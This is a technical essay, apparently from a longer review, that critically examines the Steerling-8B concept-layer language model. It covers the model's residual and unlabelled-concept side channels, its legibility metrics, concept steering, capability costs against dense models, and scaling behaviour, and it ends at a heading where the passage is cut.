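After the last transformer layer, Steerling has a list of 4,096 numbers, h, for each token. One small network, the known head, reads h and gives each of the 33,732 named concepts an activation between 0 and 1. Another, the unknown head, does the same for 101,196 concepts that have no labels. Every concept also has a learned vector, K_i if it is known and U_j if it is unknown. The model multiplies each vector by its activation and adds up the results:

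$$\hat{k}=\sum_i k_iK_i,\qquad \hat{u}=\sum_j u_jU_j,\qquad \varepsilon=h-\hat{k}-\hat{u}.$$

The residual ε is whatever part of h the concepts fail to reproduce. The final layer has a list of weights W_y for each word y, and the word's score is

$$\ell_y = \sum_i k_i\,(W_y^{\top}K_i)+\sum_j u_j\,(W_y^{\top}U_j)+W_y^{\top}\varepsilon.$$

Suppose h has only two numbers, (3, 1), and the text so far is "The judges will hear the". The word "appeal" has weights (2, 1), and three concepts are active.

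| Part | Activation | Vector | Product | Added to the score of "appeal" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Court proceedings" (known) | 0.9 | (2, 0) | (1.8, 0) | 3.6 |
| "Sport" (known) | 0.1 | (0, 2) | (0, 0.2) | 0.2 |
| An unknown concept | 0.5 | (2, 1) | (1, 0.5) | 2.5 |
| Residual | – | – | (0.2, 0.3) | 0.7 |
| Total | – | – | (3, 1) | 7.0 |

If we set "court proceedings" to zero and change nothing else, the score falls by exactly 3.6. The structure guarantees this, but the guarantee is weak because, as in the prototype model PRISM, the split alone doesn't limit what the network can compute. Even if the concept vectors were random, the residual would make up the difference and the total would still be 7.0. The edit also works only if the residual, ε, stays fixed. If the program recalculated ε after the edit, ε would grow by the 3.6 that the edit removed, and the score would return to 7.0.

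An earlier design, described by Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (2025), had no residual and passed only the known and unknown parts to the final layer. They wrote that "every prediction must go through concepts", which was true only if the unknown concepts are counted. Madsen and colleagues later compared the two designs in a 1.5-billion-parameter model and kept the residual, because training without it clearly harmed the model's predictions. Yet Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that removing the residual from the finished Steerling had only a small effect on several benchmarks. These results are compatible because Steerling's training switched the residual off at random, so the model learned to predict without it, whereas a model that never has a residual must rely on its concept heads while they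 are still poor.

### What the losses add

Steerling learns the match between the concepts and their names during pretraining, which minimizes the sum of four equally weighted losses. The first is the ordinary loss for predicting masked tokens.

The second, the concept loss, compares the known activations with the Atlas labels. A label applies to a whole chunk and doesn't say which token expresses the concept, so the model first works out the probability that the concept occurs at least once:

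$$k_c^{\text{chunk}} = 1-\prod_{t}\,(1-k_{c,t}).$$

If a chunk has three masked tokens and the activations of "football" on them are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, the result is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.4, or about 0.71. One clearly football-related token is enough to satisfy the label. The loss treats every unlabeled concept as absent, although Atlas only records the concepts it finds and never confirms that others are missing. When Atlas overlooks a concept, the loss therefore trains Steerling not to detect it.

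The third loss trains the unknown part to reproduce whatever is left of h after subtracting the labelled concepts. The fourth penalises correlation between the known and unknown parts, so that the unknown head doesn't store "football" a second time. During pretraining, these two losses adjust only the unknown head, so they can't change what the transformer learns. The named concepts can reshape the layers below only through the concept loss or the concept layer's effect on word prediction.

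Leakage could still arise, because the word-prediction loss can push a known activation to encode more than its label. To discourage this, training replaces the predicted known part with one built directly from the labels, every time at first and half the time later on. When Madsen and colleagues let the replacement rate fall to zero in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, word prediction and benchmark scores stayed the same, but the words each concept promoted fitted its name much less well, with an average rating of 2.6 out of 5 instead of 3.7. As with PRISM's clustering terms, the replacement led training to the more legible of two models that performed about equally well.

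### Four measures of legibility

Madsen and colleagues use four measures to check whether the concept layer works as intended. The table gives Steerling's results after mid-training, a second stage of training.

| Measure | What it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | Whether the model finds the labelled concepts in new text | 0.002 (lower is better) |
| Concept independence loss | Linear overlap between the known and unknown parts | 1.55 (lower is better) |
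| Concept contribution | Share of the word scores that comes from known and unknown concepts | 0.876 (maximum 1) |
| Known concept alignment | Whether the words a concept promotes fit its name | 3.77 (maximum 5) |

A concept loss of 0.002 is hardly evidence that the model detects concepts, because the loss is an average over 33,732 concepts, nearly all of which are absent from any given chunk. Atlas assigned about eight concepts per chunk in a check on new text. A model that ignored the text and gave every concept the same probability, 8 in 33,732, would have a loss of about 0.0022. Guide Labs gives a more useful figure, an AUC of 96.2% for detecting known concepts in new text, where giving every concept the same probability would score 50%.

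The independence loss detects only linear relationships. Madsen and colleagues argue that this is the right test because the word scores are linear sums. A linear test is reasonable for dividing up a score, but, as with the decorrelated concept units in image models, it doesn't show that the two parts encode different things. The loss also has no fixed upper limit and would fall if the concept vectors merely became shorter, so the value 1.55 means little except in comparison with other versions of the same model.

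Concept contribution is the figure most likely to mislead. It is the average of

$$\frac{|W_y^{\top}\hat{k}|+|W_y^{\top}\hat{u}|}{|W_y^{\top}\hat{k}|+|W_y^{\top}\hat{u}|+|W_y^{\top}\varepsilon|}.$$

For "appeal", the measure is (3.8 + 2.5)/7.0, or 90%. The known concepts alone account for 54%. If they had contributed 0.7 and the unknown ones 5.6, the measure would still be 90%, although a person could name the concepts behind only a tenth of the score. If the known concepts contributed nothing and the unknown head reproduced h perfectly, the measure would be 100%.

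So Steerling's 87.6% is an upper limit on the share that named concepts explain, and we can't tell from this measure how far below it the true share lies. In an experiment with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, compressing only the vectors of the unknown concepts lowered the contribution from about 0.90 to 0.80, which suggests that the unlabelled part had accounted for a noticeable share of it.

Taking absolute values can also overstate the contribution of large terms that cancel. If the known part adds 10 to a score, the unknown part subtracts 9 and the residual adds 1, the known and unknown parts together have a contribution of 95%, but the residual supplies half of the final score of 2.

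Unknown concepts can still be readable. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* presents a sample of 50 that the model found by itself. But people have to work out what these concepts mean after training, from the words they promote. This is post-hoc interpretability, applied to a part of the model that training didn't tie to any meaning. On its software page, Guide Labs more modestly calls this part "residual features". Barbiero and colleagues require that the output be fixed once the concepts a user understands are fixed. By that standard, the unknown concepts are a side channel, as the residual is.

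Known concept alignment is the most direct test of the names. For a random sample of concepts, Mistral rates how well the words that each concept's vector promotes most match the concept's name and description. A concept called "academic publishers" should promote words such as "Wiley", "ISBN" and "paperback". The average rating of 3.77 is close to the grade for words that mostly fit with a little noise. This is better evidence than the concept loss, partly because no pretraining loss directly optimizes for this match. However, Mistral also named the concepts, and it is given each name in advance, unlike the people in the first part of the human study.

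None of the four measures tests for leakage. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) rightly calls them tests of "necessary properties" of this particular concept layer. They also cannot show whether Steerling's transformer learned anything different from a dense one, because a dense model has no known and unknown parts to measure. Finding out would require comparing the layers beneath the concept layer with those of a dense model, for instance by using probes or circuits in matched models.

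### The layers underneath

The concept layer contains about 4% of Steerling's parameters. Almost all the rest are in 32 dense transformer layers, which produce h before the concept layer splits it. Madsen and colleagues write that they "do not claim that the entire model is human-understandable". They promise correct answers to certain questions about an output, but not an account of every unit and attention head.

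Suppose Steerling completes a sentence about a trial with "guilty", and the topic "criminal law" raises that word's score the most. The same topic would probably raise the score of "innocent" too, and the choice between them may depend on how the transformer combined the evidence earlier in the text. Even a correct list of topics is therefore a poor record of the model's reasoning.

Steerling offers two other kinds of explanation, but neither shows what happens inside these layers. The first estimates how much each word of the prompt affected the output, by moving gradually from a mask token to the real word and adding up the changes in the score. This method suits Steerling better than most models because Steerling was trained with masks. The second finds training passages that resemble the output. Guide Labs advertised this as tracing the training data that "drove the output", but Madsen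 and colleagues make clear that it measures similarity and doesn't show that a passage influenced the model.

### Steering, and the training it needed

A person who knows what a concept represents should also be able to use it to change what the model writes. The simplest way is to edit the word scores directly. To suppress a concept, one subtracts the amount its vector adds to each word's score. But the vector also lowers some words' scores, so subtracting it raises them. When Madsen and colleagues did this with "academic and commercial publishing", unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. This follows from the arithmetic but is hard to guess from the concept's name. The researchers now subtract only the positive amounts, and also push the model away from the concept inside the transformer.

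They use a different method to make the model write about a concept, adding the concept's vector to the hidden state at every masked token from a certain transformer layer onwards. They adjust the strength so that each concept raises the score of its top word by the same amount. *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, an earlier demonstration by Guide Labs, explained that masked tokens were chosen to match the training conditions.

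The exact sum cannot be used to predict the effect of this kind of steering. The added vector has to pass through the remaining transformer layers before it reaches the concept layer, and they can change it or cancel it. Even if it arrives intact, the known head may not respond, because the weights it uses to detect "football" are separate from the football vector that goes into the sum. The architecture doesn't force those weights to respond to that vector.

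Madsen and colleagues tested steering with 72 random concepts. They had the model continue a fixed prompt for 128 tokens, then used Mistral to rate the text from 0 to 2 on how strongly it expressed the concept and how well it read. After pretraining, steering brought up the concepts, with an average score of 1.07, but text quality fell from 1.11 to 0.97. About a third of the concepts never became active at any steering strength, a problem the researchers link to rarer concepts.

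At that point the concept contribution was already 0.85. Guide Labs had argued that a high contribution matters because it means that editing the concepts will change what the model does. This is true of edits to the final sum, but a large share of the score can pass through the concept layer even when many of its concepts cannot be reached from the layers below.

The researchers' explanation was that the model had never encountered an added concept vector during pretraining, so it had no reason to respond sensibly to one. They therefore included steering in mid-training, in four short phases near the start. These phases used about 400 million tokens of text in which each token had its own concept labels. The program added a concept's vector at the tokens that express it, and two extra losses rewarded the right response:

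$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{respond}} = -\log k_c,\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{express}} = -\log \sum_{y\in T_c} p(y),$$

averaged over those tokens. The first is large if the concept's activation stays low: 3.9 at an activation of 0.02, but only 0.1 at 0.9. In the second, T_c is the set of words with the highest lift for the concept, and the loss falls as the model gives them more probability. The ordinary word-prediction loss stayed on to keep the text coherent.

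After mid-training, the concept score had risen to 1.25 and the quality score to 1.06. The steering phases may not account for both gains, because mid-training also changed the data, the masking and the concept layer. Two shorter runs that differ only in the steering phases isolate their effect. The last column is the harmonic mean of the two scores, which is low if either is low.

| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
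|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Pretrained, concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Pretrained, steered | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| 10 billion more tokens, no steering phases, steered | 1.21 | 0.99 | 1.09 |
| 10 billion more tokens, with steering phases, steered | 1.24 | 1.14 | 1.19 |
| Full mid-training (150 billion tokens), steered | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

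Most of the rise in the concept score came without any steering phases. The steering phases mainly improved the quality of the text, raising its score from 0.99 to 1.14. With only 72 concepts, the difference of 0.04 in the concept score could be chance. The quality score was lower again after the full run, perhaps because so much ordinary training followed the steering phases, or because the full run used a different mixture of texts.

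Giving a concept a name and its own vector therefore wasn't enough for people to control Steerling well. The architecture fixed the vector's effect on the final sum, but the transformer had to learn how to respond when the vector appeared earlier. Similarly, in image classifiers, corrections to a concept became reliable only after training had included such corrections. Even after full training, steering Steerling gave a combined score of 1.15, no better than the 1.16 that the pretrained model had reached when the prompt described the concept.

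## What the constraints cost in capability

Steering Steerling works about as well as prompting it, so the case for its concept layer also depends on how much capability the model loses because of the layer. Researchers disagree about whether making a model legible has to reduce its capability.

### Whether there has to be a trade-off

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin called it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must trade off. Her argument is strongest for data whose variables already mean something, such as a person's age or number of previous arrests. On such data, simple models often do as well as complicated ones. One reason to expect this is a large Rashomon set, the set of models that predict about equally well, because a larger set is more likely to include a simple model. Legibility can also improve accuracy, because people who understand a model can find and fix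 mistakes in its data.

The opposing view is that capable networks depend on superposition, which makes them hard to read. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) studies how much a network gains from superposition, using a toy network much like that of Elhage and colleagues. The network compresses n features into m numbers and then reconstructs them. Feature i is present with probability pᵢ, and when present it has a random value between 0 and 2. Some features are far more common than others, as is true of words.

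Liu and colleagues controlled superposition through weight decay, a training term that normally shrinks the weights. With ordinary decay, the network stored only the most common features and kept them separate. When they reversed the term so that it pushed every feature's vector towards length 1, the network stored nearly all the features, with overlapping vectors.

A network without overlaps makes errors because features are missing. If it stores the k most common features perfectly and ignores the rest, its loss is

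$$L = \frac{4}{3}\sum_{i=k+1}^{n} p_i,$$

where 4/3 is the average squared value of a feature that is present. Without superposition, k can be no larger than m. Suppose there are 10,240 features and the frequency of the feature with rank i is proportional to 1/i^1.2. A network with room for 100 features then misses about a quarter of all feature occurrences, and one with room for 1,000 still misses about a tenth.

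With strong superposition, the network represents every feature, but the features interfere. If only feature j is present, the output for feature i is wrong by roughly the overlap between their vectors. When there are far more vectors than dimensions, the largest squared overlap can't be smaller than about 1/m, where m is the number of dimensions. The loss therefore falls in proportion to 1/m, so a network with ten times as many dimensions has about a tenth of the loss. This scaling held for a wide range of feature frequencies, and networks with strong superposition also had lower losses than the others at the same m.

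Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open language models, which represent more than 50,000 tokens in at most a few thousand dimensions. The models showed strong superposition, and their losses fell with width roughly as the toy model predicts.

The toy network has no transformer layers, so it shows what superposition does for storage but not what it does for computation. Today's language models use superposition, but this does not prove that a capable model needs it. The toy result does suggest that a language model without superposition would have to be much wider to store the same features.

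Both sides can be right, because a network can easily give each of the 23 variables in a loan dataset its own unit, but text has far more features than any layer of practical size has units. For text, the dispute is mostly about whether anyone can make wider layers efficient enough to use.

### Four kinds of cost

A constraint can exclude information that the task needs. On the robot-arm images, the strictest concept bottleneck cut accuracy from 100% to 24.9%, because its concepts captured almost nothing about shape. More training or a larger network can't recover the missing information, so the designer has to add concepts or a side channel that bypasses them.

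A constraint can also reduce how much a network of a given size can store and compute, even if all the information still gets through. Codebooks raised one language model's loss about as much as removing 60% of its parameters would have. Designers can often recover the lost capacity with a larger network or more training.

Constrained networks need extra compute partly to make up for lost capacity, but the design itself can also require it. Monet, for example, computes all its expert halves for every token, including those the router didn't select.

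Finally, legible structure takes work to label. Concept layers need labels before training. These come from people such as radiologists or, as in Steerling, from other AI models, whose labels are cheaper but less reliable. Prototypes and sparse networks need no concept labels, but someone has to work out what their parts mean after training. Gao and colleagues spent roughly one researcher-day on each of the three circuits they explained by hand.

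| Constraint | Excluded information | Lost capacity | Extra compute | Labelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict concept bottleneck | Whatever the concepts leave out | Small | Small | Before training |
| Concept layer with a side channel | None | Not yet clear | About 4% more parameters in Steerling | Before training |
| Prototypes | None in the language model PRISM, some in image models | Small to moderate | Four to five times the text in one PRISM test | Afterwards |
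| Sparse activations | Some with codebooks | Small to large | Depends on the design | Afterwards |
| Sparse weights | None | Large at a fixed width | 100 to 1,000 times | Afterwards |

### The price of sparse weights

Gao and colleagues plotted the loss of their weight-sparse models on ordinary code against the average size of the models' circuits. At a fixed width, models with fewer nonzero weights had smaller circuits but a higher loss. The best combinations form a frontier, where improving one measure makes the other worse.

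When the researchers made the layers wider but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, the loss fell and the circuits got smaller. A wider network has more places to put each nonzero weight. A tenfold increase in possible places adds about 3.3 bits of choice per nonzero weight (log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3). Each unit also has fewer connections, which makes it easier to follow.

Two other adjustments helped less. Training on more text lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger. Making the activations sparser improved the trade-off at first but then worsened it, so the models keep one activation in four.

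A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as an equally capable dense model. Widening a sparse model takes a lot of compute because computers don't skip the weights that are zero. If only one weight in a thousand is nonzero, 99.9% of the work in an ordinary matrix multiplication is multiplying by zero. Much of the extra compute may therefore be due to the hardware, and less of it to any weakness in what sparse networks can learn.

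Gao and colleagues give several reasons to expect the gap to persist:

- Graphics processors get most of their speed from circuits that multiply large, regular blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100, these circuits perform about 989 trillion operations per second, while the rest of the chip manages about 60 trillion. Scattered nonzero weights don't form regular blocks, so a program that skips the zeros has to use the slower part.
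- The H100's fast circuits do support one sparse pattern, with two zeros in every group of four weights, but it at most doubles the speed.
- Training has to consider weights that are currently zero, because any of them might become useful. Working out how to change the weights therefore still takes a dense multiplication.
- A chip designed for sparse networks would need space for wiring that can connect any weight to any arithmetic unit, so it could not pack in as much arithmetic as a chip for dense networks.

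Based on the speeds in the first point, skipping zeros should save time once fewer than about 6% of the weights are nonzero. The researchers found that it did so only below 1%, presumably because fetching scattered numbers from memory also takes time. The third point limits how much time this can save during training. A training step involves three multiplications of about equal size for each weight matrix, and only two of them can use the sparse weights. Even if those two took no time, training would be at most three times as fast.

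Some of the loss of capability is avoidable. Many units in the current models never become active, and Gao and colleagues expect better training methods and faster code to help. They are also interested in combining sparse weights with a mixture-of-experts design. But they doubt that anyone will ever train a leading model with sparse weights.

### Small models with the same transformer

The small story models of Barbiero and colleagues allow a direct comparison, because all five have the same transformer, with four layers and 128 numbers per token. One is an ordinary dense model, and the others add a concept layer:

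| Model | What reaches the output | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | Everything | 4.21 million |
| Strict bottleneck | Concepts only | 4.92 million |
| Unrestricted side channel | Concepts and anything else | 9.78 million |
| Isolated side channel | Concepts, plus a correction trained separately | 6.02 million |
| Steerling-like | Named concepts, unlabelled concepts and a residual | 6.07 million |

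The strict bottleneck's perplexity was more than ten times that of the dense model, a loss increase of at least 2.3 per token. PRISM's prototypes raised the loss by only 0.05 to 0.14. The strict bottleneck's loss rose so much because it excludes information needed to predict the next word. Concepts that describe a passage's content don't indicate whether that word is "a" or "the".

Side channels closed most of this gap. The isolated design, which did best, adds a correction r to the concept-based prediction F and trains r with the loss

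$$\mathcal{L}\big(\text{sg}[F(c)] + r,\; y\big),$$

where c stands for the concepts and y for the correct token. The symbol sg tells the program to treat F as a constant, which is how this design blocks the side channel from influencing the concept path.

Barbiero and colleagues' results don't fully support their conclusion that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is "an artefact of model design". The models with side channels came within a small factor of the dense model's perplexity but didn't match it, even though they had 43% to 132% more parameters. When the researchers switched off the isolated side channel, perplexity returned to roughly the level of the strict bottleneck. Much of the model's ability to predict words had therefore come from the side channel, which has no labels, so the explanation of the model's predictions was incomplete.

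Even unlabelled concepts can be too restrictive. When Madsen and colleagues tested Steerling's design without its residual, the model scored about 31% on HellaSwag, a test of picking the most plausible of four continuations, compared with about 36% with a residual. Guessing would give 25%, so removing the residual eliminated nearly half of the model's gain over guessing.

### Steerling's design at equal compute

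Steerling keeps the residual, so its concept layer doesn't exclude any information. The layer could still reduce capability by using parameters and compute, or by adding losses that pull training away from predicting words.

To measure the effect, Madsen and colleagues trained next-token models and diffusion models, each with and without the concept layer. For each of these four kinds, they set four compute budgets and trained four to six model sizes at each budget. A larger model uses more compute per token, so it trains on less text within the same budget. With 10¹⁹ operations, for example, a dense model with 200 million parameters can train on about 5.4 billion tokens, and one with 800 million on about 1.6 billion. A curve through the results shows the lowest loss achievable at each budget.

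They then fitted this lowest loss, L*, to a power law in compute C:

$$L^*(C) = a\,C^{\alpha_L}.$$

A separate fit to all the runs estimates a floor, L∞, which the loss would approach with unlimited parameters P and training tokens D:

$$L(P,D) = L_\infty + \frac{A_P}{P^{\alpha}} + \frac{A_D}{D^{\beta}}.$$

The table gives the results, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Model | Exponent α_L | Fall in loss with ten times the compute | Fitted floor L∞ |
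|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token, dense | −0.060 (−0.062 to −0.058) | 13% | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Next-token, with concepts | −0.070 (−0.072 to −0.067) | 15% | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Diffusion, dense | −0.053 (−0.057 to −0.049) | 11% | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion, with concepts | −0.072 (−0.075 to −0.069) | 15% | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

The concept models improved faster with compute, so the experiment provides no evidence that the cost grows with scale. Madsen and colleagues measured a difference between exponents, not a fixed difference in loss, although they call the cost "a small, fixed scaling offset". If those exponents held with more compute, the concept models would eventually overtake the dense ones.

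Madsen and colleagues plot the losses but don't state the difference in loss at the same budget, which would be the most useful figure. The dense models used between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ operations and the concept models between 10¹⁹ and 3.1 × 10²⁰, with only two budgets in common. The concept models' largest budget is about 31 times their smallest, much less than the "three orders of magnitude" the researchers mention.

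### Why the lower floor is not an advantage

With unlimited parameters and data, the loss of a next-token model with concepts and that of a dense one should both approach the unpredictability of the text itself, which is the same for both. The fitted floors, 1.19 with concepts and 1.86 for the dense model, are therefore implausible as estimates of the lowest loss each could reach.

The likely cause is the size of the concept layer in the smallest models. The layer has the same 33,732 named concepts in every model, so its size grows in proportion to the width d, while the transformer grows with d² times the number of layers. The layer accounts for 89% of all parameters when the transformer has 10 million, 12% at 1.5 billion and 4% in Steerling. The small concept models therefore do unusually badly for their compute, and some of the rapid improvement with scale comes from the layer's shrinking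 share of the parameters.

An invented example shows how this can lower the fitted floor. It has three budgets, each ten times the one before, and the concept model is worse at all of them.

| Budget | Dense loss | Extra loss from the concept layer | Concept model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.900 | 0.300 | 4.200 |
| Medium | 3.400 | 0.200 | 3.600 |
| Large | 3.025 | 0.100 | 3.125 |

The dense losses exactly fit a curve with a floor of 1.9, because the distance to the floor shrinks by a quarter at each step (2, 1.5 and 1.125). The concept model's losses exactly fit one with a floor of 1.32. That fit extrapolates the shrinking penalty as if it were ordinary progress, although the penalty can't shrink below zero.

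The real intervals also overlap, from 1.52 to 1.59 for the next-token models and from 1.95 to 2.47 for the diffusion models. Madsen and colleagues warn that the fixed concept library makes the concept models' exponents too steep, and don't claim the lower floor is an advantage.

Steerling's own training shows how misleading the steep exponent can be. It used about 250 times as much compute as the largest budget in the experiment and reached a loss of 2.72. The simple power law had predicted 2.25, and the curve with a floor had predicted 2.61.

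The shrinking share also depends on the number of concepts staying fixed, but the researchers hope to reach millions. Each named concept in Steerling uses two lists of 4,096 weights, one to detect it and one for its vector. A million such concepts would need about 8.2 billion parameters, as many as the whole model has now, unless the designers compress the lists as they already do for the unlabelled concepts.

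### Benchmarks without a dense twin

Comparing Steerling with a dense model of the same size, trained on the same text in the same way, would directly measure how much the constraints reduce capability. Training that dense model would take nearly as much compute as Steerling's pretraining, which used about 161,000 hours of processor time on Nvidia A100 chips. Madsen and colleagues don't report such a comparison. They instead compare Steerling with other groups' models, which used 2 to 16 times as much compute.

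The table shows average scores in percent. The base models' averages cover seven tests, except in the middle column, which excludes GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The averages for the instruction-tuned versions, which had further training to follow requests, cover six.

| Model | Base | Base, without GSM8K | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling 8B | 51.6 | 52.9 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 54.0 | 27.9 |
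| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 54.6 | 37.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | 62.8 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 60.4 | 54.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 61.9 | 55.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 67.3 | 51.7 |
| Average of the others | 57.8 | 60.2 | 45.4 |

Steerling's base model scores 6.2 points below the average of the other models. It beats Llama 2 and DeepSeek only because of GSM8K, and is slightly behind both on the other six tests. Its GSM8K score rose from 14.0% to 44.4% during mid-training, which included about 16 billion tokens of maths text.

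Some of Steerling's weaknesses are also unrelated to concepts. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it scored 46.4%, while the other models averaged 58.9%. Its score peaked around the middle of pretraining and then fell, which Madsen and colleagues traced to a schedule that hid a growing share of the text. In a short follow-up test, they trained the same model further on two schedules. It scored 41.6% on MMLU when the share of hidden text varied evenly and 28.0% when the share stayed high. Both versions had the concept layer, so a choice unrelated to legibility made a difference of 13.6 points, which is more than Steerling's 12.5-point deficit against the other models.

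The instruction-tuned model trails its five competitors by 11.8 points, compared with a gap of 5.7 between the base models. However, only four of the tests are in both sets, and the groups used different data and methods for instruction tuning. A good part of the gap comes from ARC-Challenge, a test of school science questions. Llama 3's reported score on it rose from 53.1% before instruction tuning to 82.4% afterwards, and LLaDA's rose from 45.9% to 88.5%. Steerling's fell from 52.3% to 50.5%, and it is unclear why.

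These comparisons show that a model with a concept layer can perform like older dense models of its size, but they can't show how much better Steerling would have performed without the layer.

Two shorter runs of Steerling's training differed only in whether they included the steering phases. The average score over five benchmarks was 51.9% with those phases and 52.0% without, so they had almost no effect on capability.

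### Whether the losses fall on rare cases

Average accuracy can hide a large loss on a few inputs. In 2019 Sara Hooker and colleagues reported that removing many of the weights from trained image classifiers barely changed overall accuracy but disproportionately hurt performance on a small number of classes and images, often unusual ones. They removed the weights to make the networks smaller, not more legible, and a network that is sparse throughout training might behave differently.

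The toy network of Liu and colleagues gives a reason to expect the same from constraints that prevent superposition. Without overlaps, the network keeps the common features and drops the rare ones. If it drops 1,000 features that each occur in one input out of 100,000, the loss rises by only 0.013 under their formula. When an average input contains one feature, as in most of their experiments, a network that stores nothing has a loss of 1.33, so the increase is about 1% of that. But on an input with one of the dropped features, the network misses that feature completely.

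There is little evidence from language models. The SoLU models, which were designed to discourage superposition, did somewhat worse than ordinary models at trivia and somewhat better at arithmetic. This fits the prediction, since trivia depends on rare facts, but the differences were small.

In Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse models, by contrast, losses on individual tokens correlate strongly with a dense model's, which suggests that sparsity did not ruin any large category of tokens. However, tokens that make up a thousandth of the text hardly affect the overall correlation. The training text is also poorly suited to testing rare cases, because language models wrote it and the researchers designed part of it to be especially simple and repetitive. A better test would train a sparse and a dense model on ordinary text to the same average loss, then compare their losses on common and rare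 tokens separately.

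## Whether models stay legible at larger scale

Most of the networks described so far are tiny compared with the models people use, and legibility might not carry over to larger ones. The scores designers use to track legibility could get worse. The scores could stay the same while the explanations grow too long to read. Or the explanations could stay short and score well, but no longer match what a person would understand from them.

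### How Steerling's measures change with compute

Madsen and colleagues calculated four scores for the small concept models from their compute experiment. These are how well a model detects the labelled concepts (concept loss), how much the named and unlabelled parts overlap (independence loss), what share of the word scores comes from concepts of either kind (contribution), and how well the words a concept promotes fit its name (alignment). For each measure m, they fitted the curve

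$$m(C) = e \pm A\,C^{-\beta},$$

where C is the training compute and e is the limit the measure would approach with unlimited compute. The sign is plus for the two losses, which fall towards their limits, and minus for the other two measures, which rise.

All four measures improved with compute, in both next-token and diffusion models. Curves based on compute alone explain 49% to 75% of the variation between checkpoints. Much of the rest reflects how the compute was split between model size and training text, which these curves ignore. When Madsen and colleagues included parameter count and training tokens as separate variables, the explained share rose to between 62% and 94%.

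They used both kinds of fit to predict the results for the much larger Steerling.

| Measure | Predicted from compute | Predicted from parameters and tokens | Steerling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| Contribution (maximum 1) | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Alignment (maximum 5) | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

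The error in the predicted contribution is larger than it looks, because the fit to compute predicted that 8.5% of the word scores would bypass the concepts and the actual share was 12.4%, almost half as much again. Madsen and colleagues stress that the independence loss turned out better than this fit predicted. The fit to parameters and tokens matched the small models more closely, but that evidently doesn't guarantee a better forecast. It predicted an independence loss of 0.62, and Steerling's was two and a half times that.

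The models in this comparison also differ in more than scale. Steerling's figures were measured after mid-training, which used different data and a modified independence loss. Before mid-training, its independence loss was 1.91. Steerling's pretraining also hid a growing share of the text, whereas training for the small diffusion models hid text at uniformly random rates.

Independence losses are hard to compare between model sizes. The loss depends on the average squared covariance between the numbers in the known part and those in the unknown part. If the width doubles while both parts keep the same norm, the variance of each number halves and the squared covariances fall to a quarter. The loss therefore falls even if the two parts are as strongly correlated as before, so some of the improvement in larger models may come from their width alone. The loss also depends heavily on training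 settings. In the small diffusion models, it was between 30 and 80 before the final phase of training, in which the model switches to its own concept predictions, and between 5 and 20 afterwards.

### What more parameters and more text each improve

Concept loss and independence loss improved mainly with the number of parameters, alignment improved mainly with the amount of training text, and contribution depended on both. So no single way of dividing a compute budget between parameters and text is best for all four.

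Alignment probably needs more text because a model has to see a concept many times to learn which words go with it. If 1.6 billion tokens are cut into chunks of 150 tokens with eight labels each, an average concept appears in about 2,500 chunks, and a rare one in far fewer. But in Steerling's own pretraining, alignment peaked near 4 in the first third of the run and ended at 3.73, even though the model kept seeing more text. The training schedules changed during the same period, so the extra text may not have caused the decline.

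The small models also can't show where the improvement will stop. Curves with very different limits look almost the same while a measure is far from its limit, and the fitted limit is often the end of the scale (0 for a loss, 1 for contribution or 5 for alignment). For the independence loss of diffusion models, the best estimate of the limit is 0, but the 90% interval extends to 3.69, more than twice the value Steerling reached.

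The limit of alignment is also hard to estimate. The best estimate is 3.92 for diffusion models (interval 3.79 to 5) and 5 for next-token models (interval 3.81 to 5). Alignment could level off just above Steerling's 3.77 or keep rising until it is perfect. Madsen and colleagues therefore treat such limits as bounds on the true plateau rather than predictions of it.

### Entanglement late in the full run

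One problem appeared only in the full pretraining run of 1.2 trillion tokens. The independence loss stayed low for two thirds of the run, then rose sharply to a peak of about 2.7. The named and unlabelled concepts had come to encode some of the same information. If an unlabelled concept also encodes football, for example, the model can still use that information after someone sets the named "football" concept to zero.

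To find the cause, Madsen and colleagues plotted the loss against the training schedules. The typical share of hidden text rose from 20% to 80% over the run and was about 60% when the problem began. By then, training was replacing the predicted named part with the true labels half as often as it had at first, and it was also correcting the unlabelled part less and less often. The final layer therefore relied increasingly on the model's own concept predictions, which were based on less and less text. They conclude that this combination made the two parts harder to keep separate.

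The explanation is plausible, but it rests on the timing of several schedules that changed together in one run. Madsen and colleagues say they didn't see the effect in their small trials, which put 1.5-billion-parameter models through much the same schedules in compressed form. Entanglement may need a larger model or a longer run, or the trials may have missed it because the measures the team tracked at every checkpoint included contribution and alignment but not the independence loss.

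Contribution did not reveal the entanglement in the full run either. It rose from 0.62 to 0.85 and was still rising while the concepts became entangled. It adds up the named and unlabelled parts whether or not they overlap, so a designer who watched only this measure would have concluded that the model was becoming more legible.

### When circuits become too long to read

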